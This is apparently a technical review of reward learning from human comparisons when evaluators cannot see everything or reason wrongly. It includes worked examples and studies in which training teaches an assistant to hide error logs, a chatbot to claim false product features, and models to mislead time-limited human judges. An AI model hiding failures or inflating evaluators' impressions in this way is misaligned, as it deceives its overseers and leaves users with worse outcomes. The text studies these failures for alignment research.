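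Overjustification is also a poor substitute for transparency, because a naive learner gains by correcting the person's underestimates but loses by correcting overestimates. An assistant that supplies pages of evidence for a successful installation may still discard the error messages from a failed one.

### Bad sensors or bad beliefs?

The theorem holds for any belief B, so the cause of the belief doesn't matter, as with the first approval in the kitchen. An evaluator who saw every command in full but didn't know what the extra instruction meant might be just as trusting as one who saw only the log.

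Lang and colleagues show that a sound reasoner with no sensors need not fare as badly on average. If the evaluator knows exactly which policy the assistant follows and how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule, then J_obs(π) = J(π) for every policy, whatever the evaluator can see.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant that hides its errors produces runs worth 11 or −5 equally often, for an average of 3. An evaluator who knows this but sees no logs would rate every run at 3, which matches the true average. They would rate an assistant that shows its errors at 3.5 and one that stops after the driver at 1, so they would still rank all three correctly. In general, if an evaluator reasons soundly, their estimates average out to the truth over the cases they might be facing.

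The individual ratings are still badly wrong, because this evaluator underrates each success by 8 and overrates each failure by 8. The errors cancel only in the average, so the evaluator can tell which policy is better but could do no better than chance at comparing two runs by the same assistant.

RLHF usually needs the second kind of judgement, because it fits one reward model to all the comparisons of particular trajectories it collects. A driver-only log is worth 1 if the assistant always stops and −5 if it always hides failures, so an evaluator who knew the policy would rate the same log differently when the policy changed. A reward model fitted once can't reflect those changes. Lang and colleagues call the assumption of a known policy unrealistic, and their main results use a fixed B.

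Training can make an accurate belief wrong by changing how often failures are hidden. Suppose that before training, half of all driver-only logs come from stopping and half from hidden failures. Evaluators who assign a 50% chance to a hidden failure are then perfectly calibrated. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, training on their ratings produces an assistant that always tries to install it and hides every failure. Every driver-only log now comes from a hidden failure, so the correct probability is 100%.

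Evaluators who noticed could become more suspicious and rate the runs again. The retrained assistant would show its errors, and driver-only logs would disappear. Eventually the evaluators would have encountered no recent hidden failures, and if their suspicion fell below 83%, the next round of training would teach the assistant to hide errors again. Filan described this as an equilibrium problem, in which the evaluator's beliefs have to match the policy they produce. Emmons and his co-authors had considered choosing B strategically, as in a game against the learner. In this example, evaluators would do best to stay suspicious of an assistant that no longer hides anything. When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, no fixed belief leads to the right policy.

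Both defects therefore contribute to the CUDA failure. The missing observation makes errors about individual runs unavoidable, and the outdated belief about the assistant lets training exploit them. Better logs would fix the failure for an evaluator who could read them, but better reasoning would fix it only if the evaluator also knew how the assistant was changing and could revise the ratings to match.

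### What happens with trained language models?

Lang and colleagues trained small learners on their installation examples using a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA case, the switch to showing errors occurred exactly where the formula predicts, which confirms the algebra. Training language models for more realistic tasks is a harder test.

The closest match is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A larger language model played the shoppers, who compared conversations before finding out whether the purchase met their needs. As training went on, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

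Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained this way. That half rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before learning whether the product met their requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. Their average utility was −0.16, slightly worse than buying nothing, on a scale from −1 for buying an unsuitable product to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. The other half used a chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. Their initial ratings were almost the same, but their average utility was 0.43. Nobody used the untrained model, so the evidence that training made matters worse comes from the simulations.

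This looks like deceptive inflation, but it doesn't fit the theory exactly. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, whereas these shoppers learned about the products from the chatbot. They couldn't see the features for themselves, and they trusted a source they might have had reason to doubt, so the experiment doesn't separate missing information from faulty inference.

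An earlier, better-known experiment has run into problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely improved correctness. In one of the story set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

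These judges had access to the story, so they lacked time more than information. But their judgements were not used in training. The reward for stories came from models fitted to other people's judgements, and the reward for programs came from an automatic check that ran two easy tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the story. The model in training was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran one of the two story set-ups with the full text and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task.

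Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original experiment is poor evidence about standard RLHF, and their objection seems right. It does less damage to the theory, since a reward model that isn't given the story is a plain case of a missing sensor. However, Lang and colleagues assume that the system in training sees everything, whereas the model in the original experiment was given a story cut short. It could seldom have found the right answer, so it could learn little except how to sound right. Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the story still cut short and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so training with a reward model that lacks the facts doesn't always make a model less accurate.

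Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found that rewarding only the final outcome raised language models' use of a forbidden tool in a search task from under 1% to about 100%. However, the effect on deception in role-play was mixed, and the reward did not come from human raters.

Together, the experiments give reasonable support for deceptive inflation when the person giving feedback can't check the outcome, though the training feedback came from simulated users, reward models or automatic scores. None tested for overjustification, and none varied the evaluators' suspicion while keeping what they saw the same. Varying suspicion this way would be the most direct test, because the theory predicts how much suspicion it takes before hiding a failure no longer benefits the learner.

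## How much can be learned when the missing observations are modelled?

The naive learner went wrong by treating the evaluator's scores as actual returns. If the learner instead knows exactly what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, it can work back from the scores to the values behind them. In some tasks, though, it can't recover all of those values, however many comparisons it collects. Lang and colleagues worked out which part it can't recover.

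### From choices back to returns

Picture the evaluator's beliefs as a table with one row for each thing they might observe and one column for each trajectory. The entry in row o and column s is B(s | o), so each row adds up to 1. This table is the belief matrix B. Multiplying it by the returns G gives all the evaluator's scores at once:

V = B·G

As before, unlimited comparisons reveal V up to an added constant.

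Suppose another return function, G̃, predicts the same choices as the true one. Then B·G̃ and B·G differ only by a constant c. Because each row of B adds to 1, adding c to every return adds c to every score. The remaining difference, D = G̃ − G − c, therefore satisfies B·D = 0. D raises some returns and lowers others so that the changes average to zero in every row. The set of such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B.

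The learner can rule out some of these changes because a return is a sum of rewards. Let Γ be the map that takes a reward for each state and adds up the (discounted) rewards along each trajectory. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some choice of state rewards can produce. G and G̃ both belong to it, and so does any constant, since all trajectories here have the same length. D must therefore belong to it too. The ambiguity is the set of changes that meet both conditions:

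ker B ∩ im Γ

Adding any member of this set to G does not change any choice probability. If the set contains only zero, the comparisons determine G up to a constant.

If an evaluator sees and understands everything, the kernel of their belief matrix B contains only zero. If observations are deterministic and two trajectories look alike, B has more columns than rows, so its kernel also contains nonzero vectors. Whether the learner can still recover the return function G then depends on Γ, the matrix that maps rewards to returns. Γ doesn't help in a one-off choice between options, because each option's return is its own reward.

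Random noise in the observations can be less of a problem. Lang and colleagues give an example with two options worth −1 and 2, where the evaluator sees the correct label two-thirds of the time and knows this. The labels therefore have expected values of 0 and 1, which shrinks the true difference of 3 to 1. A learner that knows B can scale the difference back up, even without knowing which label the evaluator saw each time.

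### Python and NumPy: the ambiguity disappears

In the NumPy example, the ambiguous log is the one that mentions only Python. The returns below are the earlier ones, plus 1 whenever Python installs. Idle steps give zero reward.

| What happens | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty | 0 |
| NumPy fails because Python is missing | Error | −1 |
| Python installs, NumPy fails | Python installed, error | 0 |
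| Python installs, assistant stops | Python installed | 1 |
| Python installs, NumPy installs quietly | Python installed | 6 |
| Python installs, NumPy installs with detailed logging | Python installed, long output | 5 |

Suppose the evaluator sees the Python-only log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a quiet installation. Taking the empty log as zero, they score the Python-only log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The learner can't work out what either outcome is worth from this score alone because, for example, both could be worth 1.5.

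In the other logs, a failed NumPy installation scores −1 without Python and 0 with it. Returns are sums of state rewards, so Python must be worth the difference, which is 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so installing Python and stopping is worth 1. The learner can now solve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × x = 1.5 and find that a quiet installation is worth x = 6.

This works as long as the evaluator assigns some probability to quiet installation, but it depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. Some people might see no value in Python if NumPy then fails. To represent them, the modeller would have to treat failure with Python and failure without it as different states with separate rewards. The modeller could then no longer infer Python's value from the two errors, so the ambiguity would return.

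### CUDA: the ambiguity remains

In the CUDA example, the log looks the same after a successful installation whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Both outcomes are worth 11, but the learner isn't told that they are equal.

Suppose that an evaluator who reads the success message thinks there is a 20% chance that error messages were suppressed. Add 8 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 2 from the reward for success without it. The score of the log changes by

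0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0

No other log involves either state, so no choice changes. The comparisons are equally consistent with the true return function and with one in which success is worth 19 when error messages are suppressed and 9 when they are not.

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, training the assistant on the false return function favours hiding errors. Hiding them appears to be worth (19 − 5)/2 = 7 on average and showing them (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5, but the true averages are 3 and 3.5. With a trusting evaluator, hiding errors is again deceptive inflation, even though the learner now has a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

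For the driver-only log, the learner can't use the NumPy method to separate stopping from hiding a failure. That method relied on an empty log appearing only when nothing had happened, but here an empty log might also result from hiding a failed attempt to install CUDA without the driver. If the evaluator is 50% suspicious of both logs, the learner could conclude, as the naive learner did, that stopping after the driver and hiding a failure are each worth −2, when they are really worth 1 and −5.

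Lang and colleagues tested the method by including B in the formula that predicts the evaluator's choices, then fitting rewards to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities. In the NumPy example, the new learner, unlike the naive one, correctly chose to install quietly at both levels of trust. In the CUDA example, it still hid errors when the evaluator was trusting. When the evaluator was suspicious and the chance of success was 10%, it correctly stopped after installing the driver, but the ambiguity remained in that case too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck.

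Modelling the evaluator can even lead to a worse choice. In another of the paper's examples, options a and b look alike and are equally good, while c looks different and is better. Suppose a, b and c are worth 1, 1 and 2, and an evaluator who sees the appearance shared by a and b thinks the two equally likely. The naive learner scores the options 1, 1 and 2 and picks c. A learner that models the evaluator can't rule out values of 5, −3 and 2, because 5 and −3 also average to 1. If it settles on those values, it picks a.

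The learner therefore needs a way to choose among the return functions that fit. It could assume that outcomes that look alike are equally valuable. That would be correct for options a and b and for the two kinds of CUDA success, but the learner would then value a hidden failure as highly as stopping. Lang and colleagues suggest acting cautiously when the remaining possibilities conflict, but leave the method to future work.

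### How accurate does the belief model have to be?

No learner will know B exactly. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator's true belief in a quiet installation is 10% but the learner thinks it is 20%. The Python-only log still scores 1.5, so the learner solves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × x = 1.5 and values a quiet installation at 3.5, when it is worth 6. Detailed logging is worth 5, so the learner turns it on, making the same mistake as the naive learner. This happens whenever the learner assumes a belief above 12.5%.

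The same error matters less when the evaluator is more trusting. If the true belief is 90% and the learner assumes 80%, it estimates the value of a quiet installation at about 6.6 and still makes the right choice. When the belief is 10%, the outcome contributes so little to the score that the learner has to multiply that contribution by ten, which also multiplies any error.

Lang and colleagues proved a general bound. Suppose the ambiguity is zero, the learner knows the evaluator's scores exactly, and its belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ. Suppose it then picks the return function whose predicted scores come closest to the evaluator's. If ρ is small enough,

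‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖·‖ measures overall size. Q doesn't depend on ρ, but it grows when two quite different return functions would produce nearly the same scores. The range of ρ that counts as small enough also shrinks in that situation. The estimate of any policy's average return is off by no more than the same bound, so a good enough belief model leads to a nearly optimal policy. How good it has to be depends on the task.

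Less can be guaranteed when the learner has limited data and the error can take any form. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a learner with a finite set of observed actions can infer a badly wrong reward if actions are continuous, even when the person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The theorem of Lang and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes finitely many trajectories, unlimited comparisons and a known choice rule.

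More encouragingly, Hong and colleagues also proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person, provided that real and modelled behaviour both respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it more attractive again. They found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but several common biases satisfied it in their experiments. Like the bound on belief errors, this result assumes that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely, so it doesn't apply to the CUDA case.

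### The belief matrix doesn't have to be rational

Like the theorem about naive learners, this algebra does not require the evaluator to reason well. Suppose an evaluator who sees "CUDA error" in the log thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a harmless warning and CUDA has installed. They score the log at 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 11 = 0.5. A learner that models the evaluator as reading the message correctly assigns a visible failure a value of 0.5. If its model of the evaluator includes the 30% belief, and it has learned from the success log that an installation is worth 11, it can solve for the true value of −4.

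The missing-sensor and faulty-inference accounts therefore use the same matrix, B, and differ in how the learner obtains it. On the missing-sensor account, the learner can calculate B with Bayes' rule if it knows what the evaluator can observe, how the environment works and how likely the evaluator thought each policy was beforehand. If observations are deterministic, the calculation divides the evaluator's belief for each log among the trajectories that could have produced that log, in proportion to their prior probabilities.

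On the faulty-inference account, the learner can't assume that evaluators give zero probability to trajectories that would have produced a different log. An evaluator who mistakes an error for a warning might give such a trajectory a 30% chance. Someone has to find out how people read the logs, for example by asking evaluators what they think happened in cases where the answer is known. The missing-sensor account also needs some measurement, because it depends on the evaluator's own prior over policies. Lang and Forré extended the ambiguity result to feature beliefs to avoid specifying a belief about every trajectory.

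Inconsistent beliefs can even help a learner that knows about them. In the CUDA example, the learner couldn't separate stopping from hiding a failure when the evaluator was 50% suspicious of both the empty log and the driver-only log. Now suppose the evaluator is, for no good reason, only 30% suspicious of the empty log. Hiding a failure is really 6 points worse than doing nothing, so the empty log scores −0.3 × 6 = −1.8 and the driver-only log scores 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. The learner can tell from the two visible errors that the driver is worth 1. Subtracting that leaves −3 for the driver-only log, which is 1.2 lower than the empty log. The extra 20 percentage points of suspicion account for that difference, so the learner can infer that hiding a failure is 1.2/0.2 = 6 points worse than doing nothing. It can now separate stopping from hiding a failure, but it still can't separate the two kinds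 of success.

A sound reasoner's beliefs can also vary in ways that help the learner. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look the same but tend to last different lengths of time. The evaluator's belief about which one occurred depends on the length of the wait, so the learner can value each state separately by comparing short waits with long ones.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that knowing how people err can matter more than whether they err. When the learner knew the type of irrationality, irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

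### Decisions under uncertainty can reveal more

Limited information can also be useful when the person's uncertainty varies from case to case. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decisions with two options, such as whether an emergency doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. The learner's task is to infer c, which describes how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

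If q is the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor has observed, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The doctor does best to treat when q ≥ c. Suppose a doctor treats patients with a 30% risk but not those with a 20% risk. Then c lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

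If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no algorithm can reliably find c from such decisions. With uncertain cases, a learner can find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs about 740.

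This result is consistent with the ambiguity theorem because the two make different assumptions about choice. Lang and colleagues assume Boltzmann choices, so even when the evaluator knows all the facts, the rate at which they pick the worse option shows how much worse they think it is. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor makes no random mistakes, so a decision made with certainty reveals which option is better but not by how much. Varying the risk reveals the size of the difference. Laidlaw and Russell's learner also knows the relationship between observations and correct decisions, which lets it calculate q for every patient. The varying suspicion in the CUDA example was useful for a similar reason.

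The assumptions are strong. The doctor has to minimise expected loss, and both the doctor and the learner have to know how likely a heart attack is given each set of observations. Laidlaw and Russell partly relax these assumptions by allowing the doctor to ignore some of the data, for instance by using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which data the doctor uses, it needs no more decisions than before. Otherwise, it can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions it needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

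A doctor who misjudges the risk is harder to model. Suppose a doctor considers the two mistakes equally bad, so c = 0.5, but overestimates risk, so that a true risk of 30% seems like 50%. This doctor treats everyone whose true risk is at least 30%. A learner that assumes the doctor's estimates are accurate would infer c = 0.3 and conclude that the doctor cares more about missed heart attacks than about unnecessary treatment.

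### When the learner can't see the state

So far, the learner has observed what happened while the person may not have. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon, using preferences generated from the true reward. When the reward model's inputs included everything those preferences depended on, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the inputs left out the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained directly on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information damaged the inferred reward rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

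Zolnouri and Cayci analysed a learner that tries to make up for such gaps by estimating the hidden state. It fits rewards to people's comparisons as if its running belief about that state were correct. The paper bounds the error in the inferred reward by the sum of three terms:

- a sampling term, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons
- a model term, which grows with the error in the learner's belief
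- a term for the bias from regularisation, which the method adds to keep the estimate stable.

More comparisons reduce only the sampling term. With the paper's choice of regularisation, the other two terms shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving their combined size requires cutting that error to about a quarter. Once the sampling term is small by comparison, improving the model of the world is more useful than collecting more preferences.

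The bound depends on mistaken beliefs about the past fading quickly, which happens if the next state depends only weakly on the current one and the observations don't separate the states too sharply. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic environments, and software installation may well be one. The constants can also be very large, because one of them grows exponentially with trajectory length.

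The "belief error" in this bound is the gap between two beliefs calculated from the same record of observations and actions, one using the learner's model of the world and the other using the true model. It is not an error in B. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people's preferences follow the belief calculated from the true model, so the person in their analysis draws the right conclusions from everything in the record.

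If that assumption fails, the learner can have no belief error and still infer the wrong values. Suppose a driver-only log conceals a failure 90% of the time, and the learner knows this, but the evaluator thinks the chance is 50% and scores the log at −2. If the learner already knows that stopping is worth 1, it solves 1 − 0.9x = −2 for the penalty x and concludes that hiding a failure is about 3.3 points worse than stopping. The evaluator actually considers it 6 points worse. The error comes from the learner's model of the evaluator, so a better model of the world can't correct it.

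## How do models represent wrong conclusions drawn from adequate observations?

People can misunderstand the same scene in many ways, so a model of faulty inference has to specify which mistake they are making. Researchers have modeled people who misunderstand what their actions do, people who wrongly predict what happens next, and people who can't judge what they see.

### Misunderstanding the controls

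Someone steering a robot may see everything it does and still press the wrong button because they misunderstand the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, explain such mistakes by the person's internal dynamics, meaning their own model of what actions cause. The paper assumes that people act almost optimally for a world that works the way they think it does:

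π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q is how good an action seems to the person, and V is how promising a state seems. The first equation is the Boltzmann rule for any number of actions. T is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the real dynamics for T, but Reddy and colleagues use the person's internal dynamics.

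As an invented example, suppose a robot stands between two charging docks. Button A moves it right and button B moves it left, but the person thinks there is a probability p that the buttons work the other way round. Let d be how much more the left dock is worth to them than the right one. If only the next step matters, then

Q(A) − Q(B) = (2p − 1) × d

If the person presses A 88% of the time, this difference is 2. They might be certain that A goes left and value the left dock more by 2, or they might know that A goes right and value the right dock more by 2. The presses determine only the product of the belief term and the value term.

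Reddy and colleagues get around this by having the learner first observe the person on tasks whose rewards it already knows. Suppose that in a practice task the left dock is worth 2 more, and the person presses A 73% of the time. Then (2p − 1) × 2 = 1, so p, the probability the person assigns to A leading to the left dock, is 0.75. If the same person later presses A 88% of the time while pursuing a goal of their own, then 0.5 × d = 2, so the left dock is worth d = 4 more to them. A learner that assumed the person knew the controls would conclude that the right dock was better by 2.

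In larger tasks, the learner searches for the internal dynamics that make the observed actions most probable. It fits a separate Q for each practice task, because the rewards differ, but a single T for all of them. A penalty keeps each Q consistent with T through the second equation. Using several tasks is important because, with only one, the search may settle on a T in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the best available state.

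The method also needs the person's misunderstanding to stay the same while the learner watches. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive, but not for a beginner who improves with every attempt. Reddy and colleagues write that the method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the right dynamics would then usually be too hard to find.

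In one simulation, the user's direction buttons were scrambled. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's rewards until it used the learned internal dynamics. Estimating rewards and dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first. In another simulation, the user acted as if a moving object had no inertia, and the learner correctly recovered that belief.

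Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The internal dynamics that best explained their play were those of a slower game. An assistant corrected the controls by predicting where each action would have taken the lander in the slower game and choosing the real action that came closest to taking it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

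The study shows that the model is useful, but not that the players believed the game was slower. Someone who knew its real speed but reacted too late might play the same way. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could help players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computation. The researchers also told players what to aim for, so the evidence that the method helps recover unknown rewards comes only from simulations.

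### A forager with the wrong odds

The people in these experiments could see the whole state. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, model an agent that sees only part of it and may also be wrong about how its world works. Their simulated animal looks for food in two closed boxes. Food appears in and disappears from each box at random, and the colour on the outside is an unreliable hint about whether the box contains food. Walking between boxes and pressing a button to open one both reduce the animal's total reward.

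The animal updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but with its own assumptions about the rates and colours. In the first box, food really appears with probability 15% per step and disappears with probability 5%. The animal assumes 20% and 10%. Just after it has emptied the box, it knows there is no food inside. Leaving the colour hints aside, its belief then changes by

next belief = (1 − belief) × 0.2 + belief × 0.9

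After one step, the animal thinks there is a 20% chance that the box holds food, and after two steps a 34% chance. With the correct rates, its estimate after two steps would be 27%, so the extra 7 percentage points are error. An animal that knew the rates would still be unsure whether the box held food, because the lid is shut, but that uncertainty would be ignorance rather than error.

The error may come from too little evidence rather than faulty inference, however. An animal that has opened the box only five times can't estimate the rates well, whereas one that has opened it thousands of times and still assumes 20% has probably drawn the wrong conclusion from adequate evidence. The model treats the assumed rates as given, so it represents both animals in the same way. Wu and colleagues write that their method can infer false beliefs that come from "incorrect or incomplete knowledge" of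 the task.

The learner receives the same colours as the animal and looks for the assumptions and costs that make the animal's actions most probable. After 5,000 steps, the learner's estimates were close to the true values. A second simulated animal with the estimated values behaved much like the first, pressing buttons about as often and spending about as long at each place.

The remaining errors offset each other. The estimates had food appearing more often and disappearing less often than the animal assumed, which would make opening a box more attractive, but they also overstated how much the animal disliked pressing the button. An animal that seldom opens a box may doubt that there is food in it or may dislike pressing the button, and its behaviour will look much the same either way. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors, at least when the animal reasons the way the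 model assumes, but they did not test this on real animals.

The model can include some odd beliefs, such as a superstition that the two boxes fill up together, if the modeller thinks of them in advance. But the animal, like the walkers modelled by Evans and colleagues, always updates correctly from its assumptions, so the model doesn't cover mistakes in updating.

### Expecting the wrong future

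People who compare clips don't control what happens in them, but their beliefs about how the world works still affect which clip they prefer, because a clip usually ends before the outcome is settled. For example, a chess player comparing two short sequences of moves will consider which side is likely to win from the position where each one ends.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A simpler version, with invented numbers, has a corridor of six cells, with the robot starting in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 6. The robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. In clip A, it takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4.

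Someone who thinks the corridor ends at a wall will prefer B, which brings the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who thinks the edges wrap around, as in some video games, will prefer A, because one more step left would take the robot from cell 1 to cell 6.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways in which a person might score a clip:

- The partial return, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), adds up the rewards in the clip itself. Standard RLHF uses this score.
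- The cumulative advantage, Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)], adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available.
- The bootstrapped return, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T), adds the rewards in the clip to the total the person expects after it ends.

The table works out each score for the corridor, using the person's own beliefs.

| Belief about the edge | Clip | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
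|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | A | −1 | −2 | −1 + 5 = 4 |
| Wall | B | −2 | 0 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Wraps around | A | −1 | 0 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
| Wraps around | B | −2 | −2 | −2 + 8 = 6 |

The partial return implausibly favours A whatever the person believes. The other two scores predict the same choices but lead a learner to different conclusions about values.

Suppose the corridor ends at a wall, but someone who thinks it wraps around chooses A. A learner that uses the cumulative advantage assumes that the person shares its own, correct map. On that map, A leads away from the treasure, so the learner has to infer a reward on the left. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return estimates r and V separately, and V doesn't have to agree with the learner's map, so it can explain the choice by a high expectation at cell 1 without placing a reward there.

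A third clip can separate the two. The robot steps left to cell 1 and then waits there for one step. The person who believes in wrapping scores this clip at −2 + 9 = 7, which is 1 less than clip A. Both clips end in cell 1, so V is the same in both, and the difference must be the reward for spending a step there. Waiting would have raised the score if the person liked cell 1 for its own sake, so the learner can conclude that they see it only as a way to reach the treasure.

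### When goals and beliefs come apart

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works more generally, given two axioms. The first is that, for some reward function, the person prefers whichever complete, endless future, or gamble between such futures, gives more expected reward in the long run.

The second axiom connects those preferences to choices between clips. It requires that the person has in mind a policy π and dynamics P that generate an imagined continuation for any clip. They prefer clip h to clip h′ exactly when they would prefer h with its imagined continuation to h′ with its own. Neither π nor P has to be correct.

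The theorem has two parts. First, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's choices between clips through their bootstrapped returns. Second, for any pair that does this, r ranks complete futures the way the person does. A learner needs the second part because it means that any pair that fits all the choices contains a suitable reward function. The person's beliefs shape V, and in the proof they change r only by subtracting a constant, the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. Subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which future is better.

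The constant is the same everywhere only because the second axiom also requires that where a clip ends has no permanent effect on the imagined future. Someone who thinks a wrong turn could trap the robot forever would violate this condition, because the long-run average would then depend on the turn.

The theorem also assumes the person can recognise the rewards a clip shows. It allows them to be wrong about what will happen after the robot reaches cell 1, but not about whether the robot is in cell 1. Marklund and Van Roy note that their paper doesn't address partial observability, and suggest combining their choice model with the analysis by Lang and colleagues.

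One test of the approach used a 5 × 5 grid and two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other thought the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring its typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a problem with 25 rewards and 25 expectations to estimate, and real tasks have far more states.

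Learning was slower when the person's expectations about the future were larger relative to the rewards in the clip, probably because those expectations then decided most of the choices. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because V, the term for those expectations, then cancels out. Researchers can sometimes arrange this, and then they don't have to model the expectations.

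### Which score do people use?

The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, as the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what would happen if people chose by one of the other scores. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data is sure to recover a suitable reward function. In the rows for cumulative advantage, the learner is given the real dynamics.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
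|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it works whenever one of the others does. Partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which V is zero everywhere.

None of the learners succeeds when people have wrong beliefs and choose by cumulative advantage. Suppose a clip shows the robot in cell 1, pushing left against the wall, and the person watching wrongly believes that moving left from there wraps around to the treasure. If they score by bootstrapped return, they will count this as a wasted step, because the robot hasn't moved. If they score by cumulative advantage, they judge the decision by what they think it should have achieved, so they give it the highest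 possible score, and the learner infers that pushing against the wall is good.

People may well judge in both ways. Someone reviewing a colleague's work might praise a sensible decision that turned out badly, or might look only at the result. The instructions could also matter, since "which robot did better?" and "which robot made better choices?" are different questions. Marklund and Van Roy collected no human choices, so their results show what follows from each way of choosing but not how common each one is. They cite the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned reward functions gave credit for future rewards, as evidence that people do look ahead.

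### Mistaking means for ends

A person's correct expectations can still mislead a learner. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. The learner used the partial return to fit rewards to people's choices between clips. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

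*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to three states. The first is a starting area with a reward of 0 per step. The second can stand for the ladder, with a reward of −1 per step, and the third for the key, with a reward of M. The agent usually needs many attempts to leave the starting area. From the ladder, it can stay or go on to the key, and from the key it returns to the starting area.

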